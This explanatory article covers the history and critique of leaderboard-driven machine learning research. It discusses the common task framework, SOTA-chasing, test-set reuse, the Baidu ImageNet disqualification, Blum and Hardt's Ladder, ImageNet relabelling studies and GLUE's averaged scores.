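# State-of-the-art chasing and leaderboard-driven research in machine learning

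## What leaderboards are and what critics say against them

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers mostly judge a new method by running it on a shared test and comparing its score with those of earlier methods. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by such scores, or in some cases by people's votes. The best published score on a test is the "state of the art", or SOTA, and many papers present beating it as the reason they deserve attention. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, call this custom the "iron rule" of machine learning, a phrase from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Under this rule, researchers justify a new idea largely by showing that it outperforms the state of the art.

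These scores now matter outside research. Companies advertise them when they release a model, and the European Union's AI Act relies on such tests in several provisions, including the one on classifying general-purpose models as posing a systemic risk. Criticism has also grown. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) covers about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that deal mainly with the faults of these tests, more than half of them from 2023 or later. Defenders reply that the field has progressed through competition on shared tests.

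A small example supplies the vocabulary. Suppose a research group wants a program that tells spam from genuine email, and has 1,200 messages that people have labelled by hand. The program learns from 1,000 of them, the training set. The group holds back the other 200, the test set, and uses them only to measure how well the program does on mail it has not met before. A metric is the rule that turns the program's answers into a number; the simplest is accuracy, the share of messages it sorts correctly. Test set and metric together make a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring answers, which other groups can use to compare systems. The group also runs an older filter that counts suspicious words. This is the baseline, an older or simpler method against which researchers compare a new one. Then a second group downloads the same data and tries something else. The leaderboard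 looks like this:

| Rank | System | Correct, of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second group's program | 181 | 90.5% |
| 2 | First group's program | 178 | 89.0% |
| 3 | Word-counting filter (baseline) | 170 | 85.0% |

The state of the art on this benchmark is 90.5%, and a third group that wants to publish will probably have to beat it. The top system classified three more messages correctly than the second. Accuracy also treats losing a message from the bank and letting an advertisement through as equally bad, which few users would. Much of the criticism of benchmarks is about construct validity, meaning whether a score measures what people care about.

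### From shared data to the common task framework

Researchers shared test data long before anyone publicly ranked their results. Around 1960, several American laboratories were working on machines that read handwriting, and each tested its method on its own samples. Orr and Kang (2024) describe in *AI as a Sport* how Highleyman and Kamentsky of Bell Labs asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the 1,800 characters on punch cards and ran other laboratories' methods on them. One method's accuracy was 19.6%, compared with the 78.4% its inventors had reported. Highleyman then mailed the cards to anyone who paid for copying and postage, warning that they made only an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard". Bledsoe, one of the method's inventors, trained it on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other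 ten. Orr and Kang think this is probably the first documented split between training and test data.

Rankings became tied to funding later, after a crisis of trust. In the 1960s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) gave AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. The results fell far short of the promises, John Pierce of Bell Labs accused speech recognition researchers of living off glamour and deceit, and funding collapsed in the first "AI winter". Koch and Peterson (2024), who interviewed 45 people from across the field's history for *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, attribute the failure to how AI research was evaluated. The field's founders disagreed about what intelligence was and demonstrated their theories on toy problems such as stacking blocks, with no common measure to settle their disagreements. Most sciences rely on what Koch and Peterson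 call organic evaluation, in which a community decides over years, by many criteria, which ideas to take up. Early AI never reached agreement that way, and DARPA replaced organic evaluation with formal evaluation, in which a central body scores everyone on one or a few measures.

Programme manager Charles Wayne introduced this in 1986. Each project received a detailed task definition and a numerical measure of success, and a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran the tests. The proceedings of DARPA's March 1987 speech recognition workshop in San Diego record the arrangement at an early stage. Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Texas Instruments and others reported their progress, the National Bureau of Standards (NIST's earlier name) attended, and the programme manager told the group that performance evaluation and the need for databases would get considerable attention.

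The linguist Mark Liberman calls this arrangement the common task framework. The statistician David Donoho, who took up the term, lists three parts: a public set of labelled training data, enrolled competitors who all try to learn a prediction rule from that data, and a referee who runs each submitted rule on test data the competitors never see and automatically reports the score.

Researchers did not enjoy these evaluations at first; one compared them to "being in first grade again". But funders could see whether they were getting anything for their money, and speech and language research then had nearly continuous support for three decades. Laboratories began scoring their own systems every hour on held-out data, and some joined the evaluations without a DARPA grant. Liberman concludes that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year towards a floor that depends on the task and the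 data, mostly through many small improvements, and that a 1% improvement can be worth celebrating. Donoho argues that the areas where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those where people applied this evaluation framework systematically.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives a darker account of the same history. According to the article, DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, showed that the most advanced AI could not beat simple statistical methods, and this helped bring on a 25-year AI winter. Both accounts may be partly right, since groups that wrote rules by hand lost standing while groups that used statistical methods kept their grants. But a 25-year winter for the whole field is hard to reconcile with the steady funding for speech and language research.

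The Netflix Prize brought the format from government to a private company. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered $1 million to whoever could improve the accuracy of its film recommendations by 10%. It released 100 million customer ratings, kept a private test set and showed every team's standing on a live public leaderboard. About 40,000 teams formed. The winners reached the target in 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used it because the added accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. By then Netflix had also begun streaming films, and viewing data was more useful to it than star ratings. The leaderboard had measured progress in rating prediction well enough, but that task no longer mattered much to Netflix.

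### SOTA-chasing and its costs

In 2022 the computational linguists Kenneth Church and Valia Kordoni defined SOTA-chasing, a long-standing complaint about leaderboards, as publishing papers that report state-of-the-art numbers but contribute little of lasting value to the literature. The definition excludes records that come with an explanation or with a method that others go on to use. Church and Kordoni object to treating a record as a substitute for a finding, not to evaluation itself, and they think well of Wayne's programme. They identify three harms of SOTA-chasing.

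Church and Kordoni's first criticism is that leaderboards draw attention to who won. They contrast this with the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search systems that DARPA and NIST founded in 1992, where participants sign a form that forbids them to advertise their results. An overview of one TREC track grouped the entries into large pretrained language models, other neural networks and traditional methods, and reported that the three groups finished in that order, so readers learned how the types of method compared rather than just who won. A 2019 question-answering competition gave more prominence to the winners. The organisers gathered 18 datasets, six each for training, validation and testing, and asked for papers on interpretability, error analysis and transfer between kinds of text, but the competition's page led with a leaderboard and congratulated the winners.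 Church and Kordoni point out that regrouping the datasets in several ways might have shown when a skill learned on one kind of text transfers to another.

Leaderboards also crowd out other disciplines. Linguists, lexicographers, psychologists and philosophers used to come to the meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and many no longer feel welcome there. Reviewers sometimes suggest that hand-built dictionaries of word meaning have lost their relevance now that neural language models work so well. In the position paper *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument. They compare the history of ideas to exaptation in biology, in which a trait that evolved for one purpose later proves decisive for another. An idea can find its second use only if somebody keeps working on it while it scores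 badly. In the late 1990s, the field shifted its attention from neural networks to support vector machines, which looked stronger on the benchmarks of the day. Neural networks came back once there was enough data and computing power. Neural machine translation existed in 1997 but took nearly two decades to catch on. A newcomer has to show a new idea and also match rivals who have had years to tune their systems to the test.

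The harm done by this delay is hard to estimate. The neural translators of 1997 lacked the hardware to win under any evaluation method, and Lotfi and colleagues grant that benchmarks eventually validated the approach. Their strongest point concerns ideas that nobody kept working on, and there can be little direct evidence about those.

The third criticism is that leaderboards inflate expectations. A system that beats people on a benchmark has often done so on an easier task than the benchmark's name suggests. The organisers of a 2019 machine translation evaluation warned that the previous year's findings of parity with humans had not held up for the same language pairs, but people remember the findings and not the warning. Church, who worked for a Chinese company without speaking Chinese, found its live translation amazingly good but still far worse than a human interpreter. He and Kordoni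 feared that inflated claims could bring on another AI winter, though none has come so far.

They trace SOTA-chasing to two root causes, one of which is weak leadership. They argue that Wayne and his contemporaries chose tasks with a long-term plan, but that the agenda now comes from websites that list datasets and record scores, where a first-year student's click counts as much as a textbook author's. Students, they add, reasonably pick projects likely to get into the next conference.

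The other cause is poor reviewing. ACL had just moved to a system in which software assigned papers to reviewers with little manual correction. The conference had also dropped the subject areas whose chairs knew the experts, and it required all authors, including students, to review. Authors who cannot count on a knowledgeable reviewer need an argument that works on anyone, such as a higher score.

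The account of incentives is plausible, but it rests on experience, not on a count of what reviewers accepted before and after the change. Church was already complaining in 2017, several years before ACL changed its system, that the literature was turning into a giant leaderboard. The new system can therefore at most have made an old habit worse. Small gains are not a symptom of missing leadership, since Liberman describes them as the normal way forward under DARPA too.

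### Hardt's defence

Moritz Hardt has made the best-known case for benchmarks, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and accepts nearly all the criticism of them, agreeing that they narrow research, invite gaming, reproduce social biases, depend on badly paid annotators and favour large companies. Benchmarks also broke the one rule that was supposed to make them work. Statistical theory calls for a secret test set, as in DARPA's framework, but practitioners put theirs on the internet, where model builders downloaded them millions of times and competed for years over small gains on the same questions. According to the theory, the scores should have become worthless, yet the field advanced.

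His explanation is that models keep their order even when their scores change. A model that scores 90% on one collection of images may score much lower on a similar one, but it tends to beat the same models on both. If so, a leaderboard's ranking is more reliable than its scores.

Donoho also argues that competition should speed up progress because, when everyone shares data and code and tries to beat the same score, researchers can check a rival's claim and build on it with almost no effort. He calls this frictionless reproducibility. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht has answered that machine learning then behaves like a huge evolutionary search that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible" and ignores the others. His remark also weakens Donoho's claim that success follows the common task framework, because funders and organisers apply the framework to tasks with clear right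 answers and plenty of data, where one would expect machine learning to do well anyway. No comparable field went without benchmarks, so nobody can say how much of the progress they caused. We can conclude only that heavy competition on public test sets did not stop progress, as statisticians had good reason to fear it would.

Hardt does not assume the luck will last. Language models learn from huge scrapes of the web, so nobody outside the developer knows which models were already trained on material like the test. He suggests training each model briefly on the same task-specific data before the test, so that all are equally prepared. Benchmarks that merge many tasks into a single ranking are less stable, because adding a weak model to the list can reorder the strong ones. As models become as capable as the people and programs that grade them, reliable grading becomes scarce.

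### How a score can mislead

Several faults can make a leaderboard score look better than the system behind it, and the spam filter example shows how they differ. Suppose the second group tries fifty adjustments, checks each against the 200 test messages and keeps whatever raises the score. Some of the adjustments help with all mail, while others merely suit those 200 messages. Adaptive overfitting is the inflation in scores that comes from repeatedly choosing methods by their results on the same test set. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that the usual guarantee assumes the model does not depend on the test data, and that the first change a team makes after seeing its score breaks this assumption. The public score can then keep rising while true performance stays the same. However, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019)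 found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over a hundred competitions.

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. With the spam filter, this would take a careless mix-up of files. It is hard to rule out for a language model trained on much of the web, and Orr and Kang mention a widely used training collection that turned out to include examples from a well-known language benchmark. Contamination can happen without repeated testing and without the team knowing.

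Selective reporting means testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. This raises the published score even if nobody adjusts a model after seeing its score. Some companies have done this by testing variants privately before they appeared on a public leaderboard.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. If every new filter gets 198 or 199 of the 200 messages right, the order at the top depends on one or two odd emails. Lotfi and colleagues judge that the leading benchmarks had largely saturated by mid-2026, and that the field responds by building a new benchmark and carrying on as before.

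Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, underlies several of these faults. It holds that once people compete to raise a number, the number becomes a poorer guide to whatever it used to indicate. The law doesn't specify how much poorer, so judging whether a particular leaderboard has become slightly less informative or lost its meaning requires evidence about that leaderboard.

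### The best of twenty equal models

Luck alone can put models at the top of a leaderboard, even if no one cheats or overfits. Suppose twenty teams each build a model that would get 80% right on an endless supply of questions, and all twenty models take a test of 1,000 questions. Their scores will typically differ from 80% by about the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points.

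Suppose twenty models each have a true accuracy of 80%, their errors are independent, and they are tested on 1,000 questions. The highest of twenty draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the centre, so the winner's expected score is 80 + 1.87 × 1.26, or about 82.4%. The expected score in last place is about 77.6%. The scores therefore spread over almost five points, and the winner leads the runner-up by about 0.6 points on average, even though the models are equally accurate. On a fresh set of 1,000 questions, the winner's expected score would be 80% again. The same calculation applies when one team builds twenty versions of a model and publishes the best.

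The gains that researchers celebrate are small by comparison. Liberman's 1% is less than half of what the winner gains here by chance. Even without selection, the difference between two independent scores on this test has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a new model would need a lead of roughly 3.5 points to be significant at the conventional 95% level. For a one-point lead to be significant, the test would need about 12,300 questions. On the 200 spam messages, a single score near 90% has a standard error of 2.1 points, which is larger than the second group's lead of 1.5 points.

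Real models' errors are correlated, because models tend to miss many of the same questions. If the scores of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the winner's expected gain from luck is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5 it falls from 2.4 points to 1.7, and if all twenty models miss exactly the same questions it is zero. Because errors overlap, comparing two models question by question can also detect a smaller true difference than comparing their totals. Longer tests reduce the winner's luck too. On MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions that companies have often cited when presenting language models, the standard error is about 0.34 points at 80% accuracy, so the best of twenty equal and independent models would gain about 0.6 points by chance.

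## ImageNet and the reuse of one test set

ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs. For most of the 2010s, the best-known leaderboard in machine learning ranked programs by how well they recognised what these photographs showed. In the contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, programs assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, such as school bus, zucchini or a particular breed of dog. ImageNet's makers searched the web for pictures of each category, then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm that the object was there. Researchers usually report top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose label matches the program's first guess, or top-5 accuracy, the share whose label is among its first five guesses.

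The organisers kept one set of test images on their own server and limited how often a team could submit answers. The validation set of 50,000 images was public and could be used without limit, and most papers developed and tested their models on it.

In 2012 an eight-layer neural network called AlexNet beat the other programs by a wide margin, and Quanta Magazine dates the "deep learning revolution" from this result. AlexNet was a convolutional network, a type that passes the same small filters over every part of an image. The technique was old and most researchers had neglected it. According to the blog post *Baidu and the Imagenet Challenge* (2015), AlexNet's designers combined it with clever engineering and new ideas for keeping a network from memorising its training data. AlexNet's success on the benchmark revived the technique, which is a counterexample to critics' claim that benchmarks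 suppress unfashionable ideas.

### The Baidu episode

By 2015 large companies were competing on ImageNet over tenths of a percentage point. Baidu claimed an error rate of 4.58%, less than half a point below Google's and Microsoft's, according to the BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test* (2015). The organisers then found that Baidu's team had broken the rules of the test server, which allowed two submissions a week. According to their 2 June statement (ImageNet, 2015), the team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in one five-day period in March. The limit would have allowed one team about 48 submissions between those dates.

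The organisers told Baidu that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's. They also asked the company not to use the server or enter the challenge for 12 months, because the challenge's tasks shared data and any later entry might build on what the team had learned. The team apologised for a "mistake". Baidu dismissed the lead scientist after finding that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, as Stephen Chen reported in the South China Morning Post.

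According to the organisers, extra submissions let a team pick the luckiest of many nearly identical systems and choose its next research step by looking at test results. The first advantage is small on a test of 50,000 images. If 200 equally good and independent systems had a true error rate of 4.6%, the best would beat the average by about a quarter of a percentage point. Baidu's entries were variants of one another, so luck would have helped less. Even so, a tenth of a point could matter when rivals were less than half a point away. Choosing research steps by test results can do far more damage.

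### How random guesses climb a leaderboard

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that a contestant can climb a public leaderboard without learning anything about the task. They studied Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle gives contestants test examples without the answers and secretly divides them into two parts. Scores on one part appear on a public leaderboard during the competition, and scores on the other, private part decide the winner.

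Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 12,000 yes-or-no questions, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. Their attack has four steps:

1. Answer all 12,000 questions by flipping a coin, and submit the answers. Repeat this many times with fresh coin flips.
2. Note the public score of each submission. On average it is 50%, but chance puts some submissions slightly above that and others slightly below.
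3. Throw away every submission that scored below 50%.
4. Combine the remaining submissions by majority vote, question by question, and submit the result.

This works because each public score reveals a little about the hidden answers. A coin-flip submission gets about 2,000 of the 4,000 public questions right, give or take 32. The submissions that survive step 3 average about 2,025, so each of their answers to a public question has about a 50.6% chance of being right. A majority vote over many such submissions is right more often than any one of them. With 200 submissions, about 100 survive and their majority gets roughly 55% of the public questions right. With 1,000 submissions, the public score reaches about 61%. The combined answers are still coin flips on the 8,000 private questions, where they score about 50%.

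The attacker doesn't need to know which questions are public. Rounding the published scores doesn't help much unless the rounding is very coarse. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, but with 4,000 questions, scores would have to be rounded to about 1.6 percentage points before the rounding began to hide the signal.

The inflation from this attack, which uses earlier scores to choose later submissions, grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of public questions. If contestants instead fix all their submissions before seeing any score, the largest error grows only in proportion to √((log k)/n). For 1,000 submissions and 50,000 questions, ignoring constant factors, the first formula gives about 14 percentage points and the second about one.

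Honest researchers rarely submit random guesses, but they do try many variations, keep those that raise the score and combine them. The attack is an exaggerated version of that habit, which is why the limit of two submissions a week mattered.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed a fix, the Ladder, that limits what a contestant learns from each submission. It compares each new submission with the contestant's best result so far. If the error rate has fallen by more than a fixed margin, the leaderboard shows the new rate, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it keeps showing the old one. With a margin of one point and a best error of 20%, a contestant who reaches 19.4% still sees 20%, while one who reaches 18.7% sees 19%.

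Under this rule, most submissions reveal almost nothing about the hidden answers. With a margin of one point, the displayed error can fall at most about 100 times, however many submissions there are, which limits how much the contestant can learn. Blum and Hardt use this to prove that, with high probability, the gap between the displayed score and the true performance of the contestant's best submission is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound holds for any strategy, including one that uses every earlier score, and it grows so slowly with k that doubling the number of submissions barely changes it.

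The guarantee covers only the best submission, and it is loose at realistic sizes. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 questions, the formula gives an error bound of about 16 points before any constant factor. The experiments are more convincing. Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, using a rough significance test, against a strengthened random-vote attack. The displayed score rose no more than expected from the luckiest of that many random submissions, while the score under Kaggle's method moved far from the truth. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the Ladder's rankings differed from Kaggle's only by small swaps. When they compared the ten leading public entries on the private data, only those ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first.

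Later work found two weaknesses. A team with many accounts gets a fresh ladder for each, and the test data needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). Thirty accounts, as in the Baidu case, would require about thirty times as much data. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a second weakness, which causes severe overfitting when the test sample is small.

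Blum and Hardt suggested that scientists who use a test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are in effect already following the Ladder. This may be one reason why reuse does less damage than theory allows.

### Rebuilding the test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested directly whether years of reuse had inflated ImageNet scores, by running existing models on 10,000 new images. They collected the images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and giving Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions. They tested dozens of published models, from methods that preceded AlexNet to the state of the art.

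Top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model dropped from 83% to 72%, and its top-5 accuracy from 96% to 90%, which cancelled about five years of progress. But the models kept nearly the same order:

| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on new images | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
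| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A drop like this could have three causes. One is chance in drawing the new images, but with 10,000 images that accounts for about one point either way. Another is adaptive overfitting to the old test set. The third is that the new images differ in kind from the old ones, despite the care taken.

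Recht and colleagues distinguished between the last two by comparing early and late models. Later models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than early ones did. Overfitting should have made them lose more, because they came out of more years of tuning on the same original images. Across all the models, new accuracy was approximately 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the original images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images on which researchers had probably tuned even more because it takes so little compute, each original point corresponded to about 1.7 new ones.

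They attribute the drop to the new images being slightly harder. To test this, they built three versions of the new set, all with correct labels, that differed in how many workers had picked each image as an example of its category. When an average of 73% of workers had picked each image, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set. At 85% it was 3.2 points lower, and at 93% it was 2.1 points higher. These data cleaning choices moved accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks after AlexNet.

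Recht and colleagues could not rule out every form of overfitting, because reuse that lowered every model's true accuracy by the same amount would have produced the same order and slope. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) cites later research that traced the drop to a statistical bias the replication had accidentally introduced. This makes overfitting an even less likely cause.

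The overall order in the table held across a range of 60 points, but the top model fell to third and the fourth rose to first. ImageNet accuracy could be used to distinguish a good design from a mediocre one, but it was much less reliable for identifying the best model, which is what a state-of-the-art claim is about.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Comparing scores on an old test set and a rebuilt one always mixes the effects of reuse with those of differences between the old and new data. Most Kaggle competitions avoid this because the company splits one set of examples at random into public and private parts. The private score therefore measures the same thing as the public one, but on examples that have not been reused. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least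 1,000 submissions.

The researchers looked most closely at the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy. In all but one, private scores rose almost in step with public ones, and the exception had a flawed split. Among the top 10% of submissions, the two scores tracked each other less closely. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, which drew 24,532 submissions, the leaders' public scores were about a percentage point higher than their private ones. Five competitions had large gaps between public and private scores. In each, the organisers had split the data badly or used very few examples, in one case only 90 in the public test set. The researchers suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

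In their most sensitive check, they did find traces of reuse. For each submission, they calculated how likely a gap of the observed size would be under a random split. In most of the leading competitions, gaps were larger than chance predicts, most often among the top submissions and least often among teams' first submissions. Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern, but related models and very large test sets can also produce it, and most of the gaps were below one point.

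Roelofs and colleagues conclude that limits on test set reuse may not make results more reliable. Their data can't settle this, because Kaggle limited how often contestants could submit during the competitions.

Ranks can change even when gaps in score are small. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest about the Higgs boson with close to 2,000 participants, in which the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. The team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its score. *MLE-bench* (2024), a test by OpenAI researchers of how well AI agents do in old Kaggle competitions, compares the agents with the private leaderboards because human submissions sometimes overfit the public ones.

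### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation is that the models tend to get the same images right and wrong. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) took the 66 ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues had tested and counted, for each of the 2,145 pairs, how often both models were right or both were wrong. If two models with error rates μ₁ and μ₂ made mistakes independently, this would happen on a share μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂) of the images. That share averages 62% for these pairs, but the observed average was 85%. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on the same 4.7%.

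When models make many of the same errors, luck separates their scores less, so picking the highest score gains little. Mania and colleagues used this to bound how many models can be tested on the same images. By the standard calculation, researchers could test about 257,000 models, chosen in advance, on ImageNet's 50,000 images and have a 95% probability that every measured accuracy is within one percentage point of the true accuracy. Accounting for the models' similarity raises that number about fourfold. If all models also get the easy images right and err independently on the rest, the number rises to about 100 million. That assumption isn't quite true of real ImageNet models, but Mania and colleagues think the error probably makes their figure too low.

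It is unclear why the models are so similar. Shared training data and design habits are likely reasons, and critics have the same things in mind when they complain that benchmarks narrow research. The test set may have remained useful despite its reuse partly because researchers were not trying very different approaches.

The absence of serious overfitting extends beyond image benchmarks. Liao, Taori and colleagues (*Are We Learning Yet?*, 2021) reviewed 107 papers that examine evaluation in various parts of machine learning. They report little or no overfitting from test set reuse on several popular benchmarks, including the Netflix Prize and a reading comprehension test. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with categorical answers, and they warn that those with numerical answers may be more vulnerable.

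Their review also describes a problem that a new test set would not reveal. In 2018 a collection of small training tricks raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, an older ImageNet model, by four points, enough to overtake newer and supposedly better designs. The leaderboard had ranked the finished systems correctly, but readers were wrong to take the ranking as evidence for the newer designs, because part of the difference came from how carefully each team had trained its model.

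### What the labels rewarded

All these tests rely on the labels being right, which Beyer and colleagues questioned. ImageNet gives every picture one label, although many pictures show several objects. A photograph of a desk may be labeled "monitor" even though a keyboard, a mouse and a lamp are just as prominent. The original annotators judged one proposed label at a time, so they could accept "quill" for a picture of a feather boa. Some categories are practically duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "laptop" and "notebook".

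To repair this, Beyer and colleagues had a group of models propose labels for each validation image. They kept the original label where every model agreed with it, and sent the remaining 24,889 images to human raters, five for each task, who saw up to eight candidate labels together and marked each as present or absent. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and the researchers dropped the other 3,163, which were left with no label. Under the new measure, which they call ReaL accuracy, a model is right if its first guess is any of the accepted labels. The method could not catch mistakes that all the models shared with the original annotators.

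Among the weaker half of the models tested, each point gained on the original labels corresponded to a gain of 0.86 points in ReaL accuracy. Among the stronger half, it corresponded to only 0.51 points, so the recent gains were real but about half as large when measured with ReaL labels.

Beyer and colleagues traced much of the shortfall to the models having learned which of several correct answers ImageNet's annotators tended to choose. Pictures of desktop computers, for example, usually also show a monitor and a keyboard. A model that recognised everything in these pictures and named one of the correct objects at random would match the ImageNet label about 30% of the time. Two of the leading models matched it 71.1% of the time.

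This helps reconcile the study with that of Recht and colleagues, who found that later gains carried over in full. Their new test set had labels collected in the old way, so it rewards the same habit as the original and the gains persist, but they shrink when the images are relabelled according to what they actually show.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. They also found that a third of the images deserve more than one label, and that 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. If the 12% figure is correct, a model that never made a mistake would score at most about 88% on the original labels. In 2020 Beyer and colleagues combined three models and reached 89.0%, which would be hard to do without repeating some of the annotators' errors. Yet Volkov and colleagues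 report that researchers still mostly use the labels from 2012, and that top-1 accuracy on ImageNet remains the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition. Better labels have existed for years but have not replaced the old ones, perhaps because scores on the new labels can't be compared with earlier scores.

### Whether the order carries over

Model rankings on ImageNet mostly hold on other image collections as well as on new ImageNet pictures. Recht and colleagues cite a study by Kornblith and others, who retrained ImageNet models on different collections and found that the better ImageNet models usually did better there too. Hardt makes the same claim in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and describes a harder test, in which researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, as different from ImageNet as they could make it except in size.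 They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order.

Hardt bases his view that rankings are more reliable than scores on results like these. The evidence supports him for differences of several points between designs, and ImageNot makes it hard to argue that those differences depended on one set of photographs. It supports him much less for the narrow leads at the top of the leaderboard. Agreement among research datasets also doesn't show whether a better ImageNet model is better at a practical job, such as reading X-rays. Liao and colleagues point out that many popular benchmarks exist only to compare algorithms and don't represent any real application. When they wrote, research on how well benchmark results carry over had only recently begun.

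The 2026 relabelling raised measured accuracy by at most 1.2% for models trained in the usual way on labelled images, but by 5 to 6% for multimodal language models, which handle both text and pictures. If these are percentage points, a conventional model that led a multimodal one by three points on the old labels would trail it on the new ones. In the ImageNot experiment, every design had the same training data, so none could gain an advantage from data that better reflected the annotators' habits. Today's leaderboards often compare models trained very differently, and even a correct ranking of such models under one set of labels may not hold under another.

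## GLUE and SuperGLUE: ranking language models by an average score

ImageNet ranks programs on a single task. In 2018, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, wanted a broader test, because most of their systems could do only one job. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined nine existing English datasets into the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), which they designed to favour models that carry knowledge of language from one task to another. A team ran its system on all nine test sets and uploaded the answers to a website. The site's leaderboard showed the nine scores and their average, and ranked systems by the average.

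Several of the tasks involve natural language inference. The system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge".

In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured how well people do on GLUE to see how much room for improvement was left. They hired non-expert workers online and gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task. They then had five workers label each of up to 500 test examples per task and scored the majority answer. The table compares the workers with BigBird, which led the leaderboard on 24 May 2019 and was a variant of Google's language model BERT.

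| Task | What the system decides | Test examples | People | BigBird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 1,000 | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive | 1,800 | 97.8 | 95.6 |
| MRPC | Whether two news sentences mean the same | 1,700 | 83.6 | 89.7 |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 391,000 | 70.0 | 81.2 |
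| STS-B | How similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | 1,400 | 92.7 | 89.3 |
| MNLI | Whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither | 20,000 | 92.4 | 87.7 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 5,400 | 91.2 | 95.8 |
| RTE | Whether a premise entails a hypothesis | 3,000 | 93.6 | 85.1 |
| WNLI | Whether a sentence still holds after a noun replaces its pronoun | 146 | 95.9 | 65.1 |
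| **Average** | | | **87.1** | **83.9** |

When GLUE appeared, the best system averaged 70.0. By early July 2019, little more than a year later, a newer system had reached 88.4, 1.3 points above the human average.

### What the average did

Each task counts for one ninth of the GLUE score, whatever its size. One WNLI question therefore affects the score about as much as 2,700 Quora question pairs. The average also combines different metrics, since most tasks use accuracy but CoLA uses a correlation coefficient on which uninformed guessing scores zero.

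A single small task, WNLI, can change the GLUE average substantially. In May 2019, no system on the leaderboard did better on it than the 65.1 scored by always giving the more common answer. Researchers then found a way to generate extra training data for it, and the best score rose to 90.4. A gain of that size adds 2.8 points to the GLUE average, about twice the margin by which the record system beat the human estimate in July. That system scored higher than the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks.

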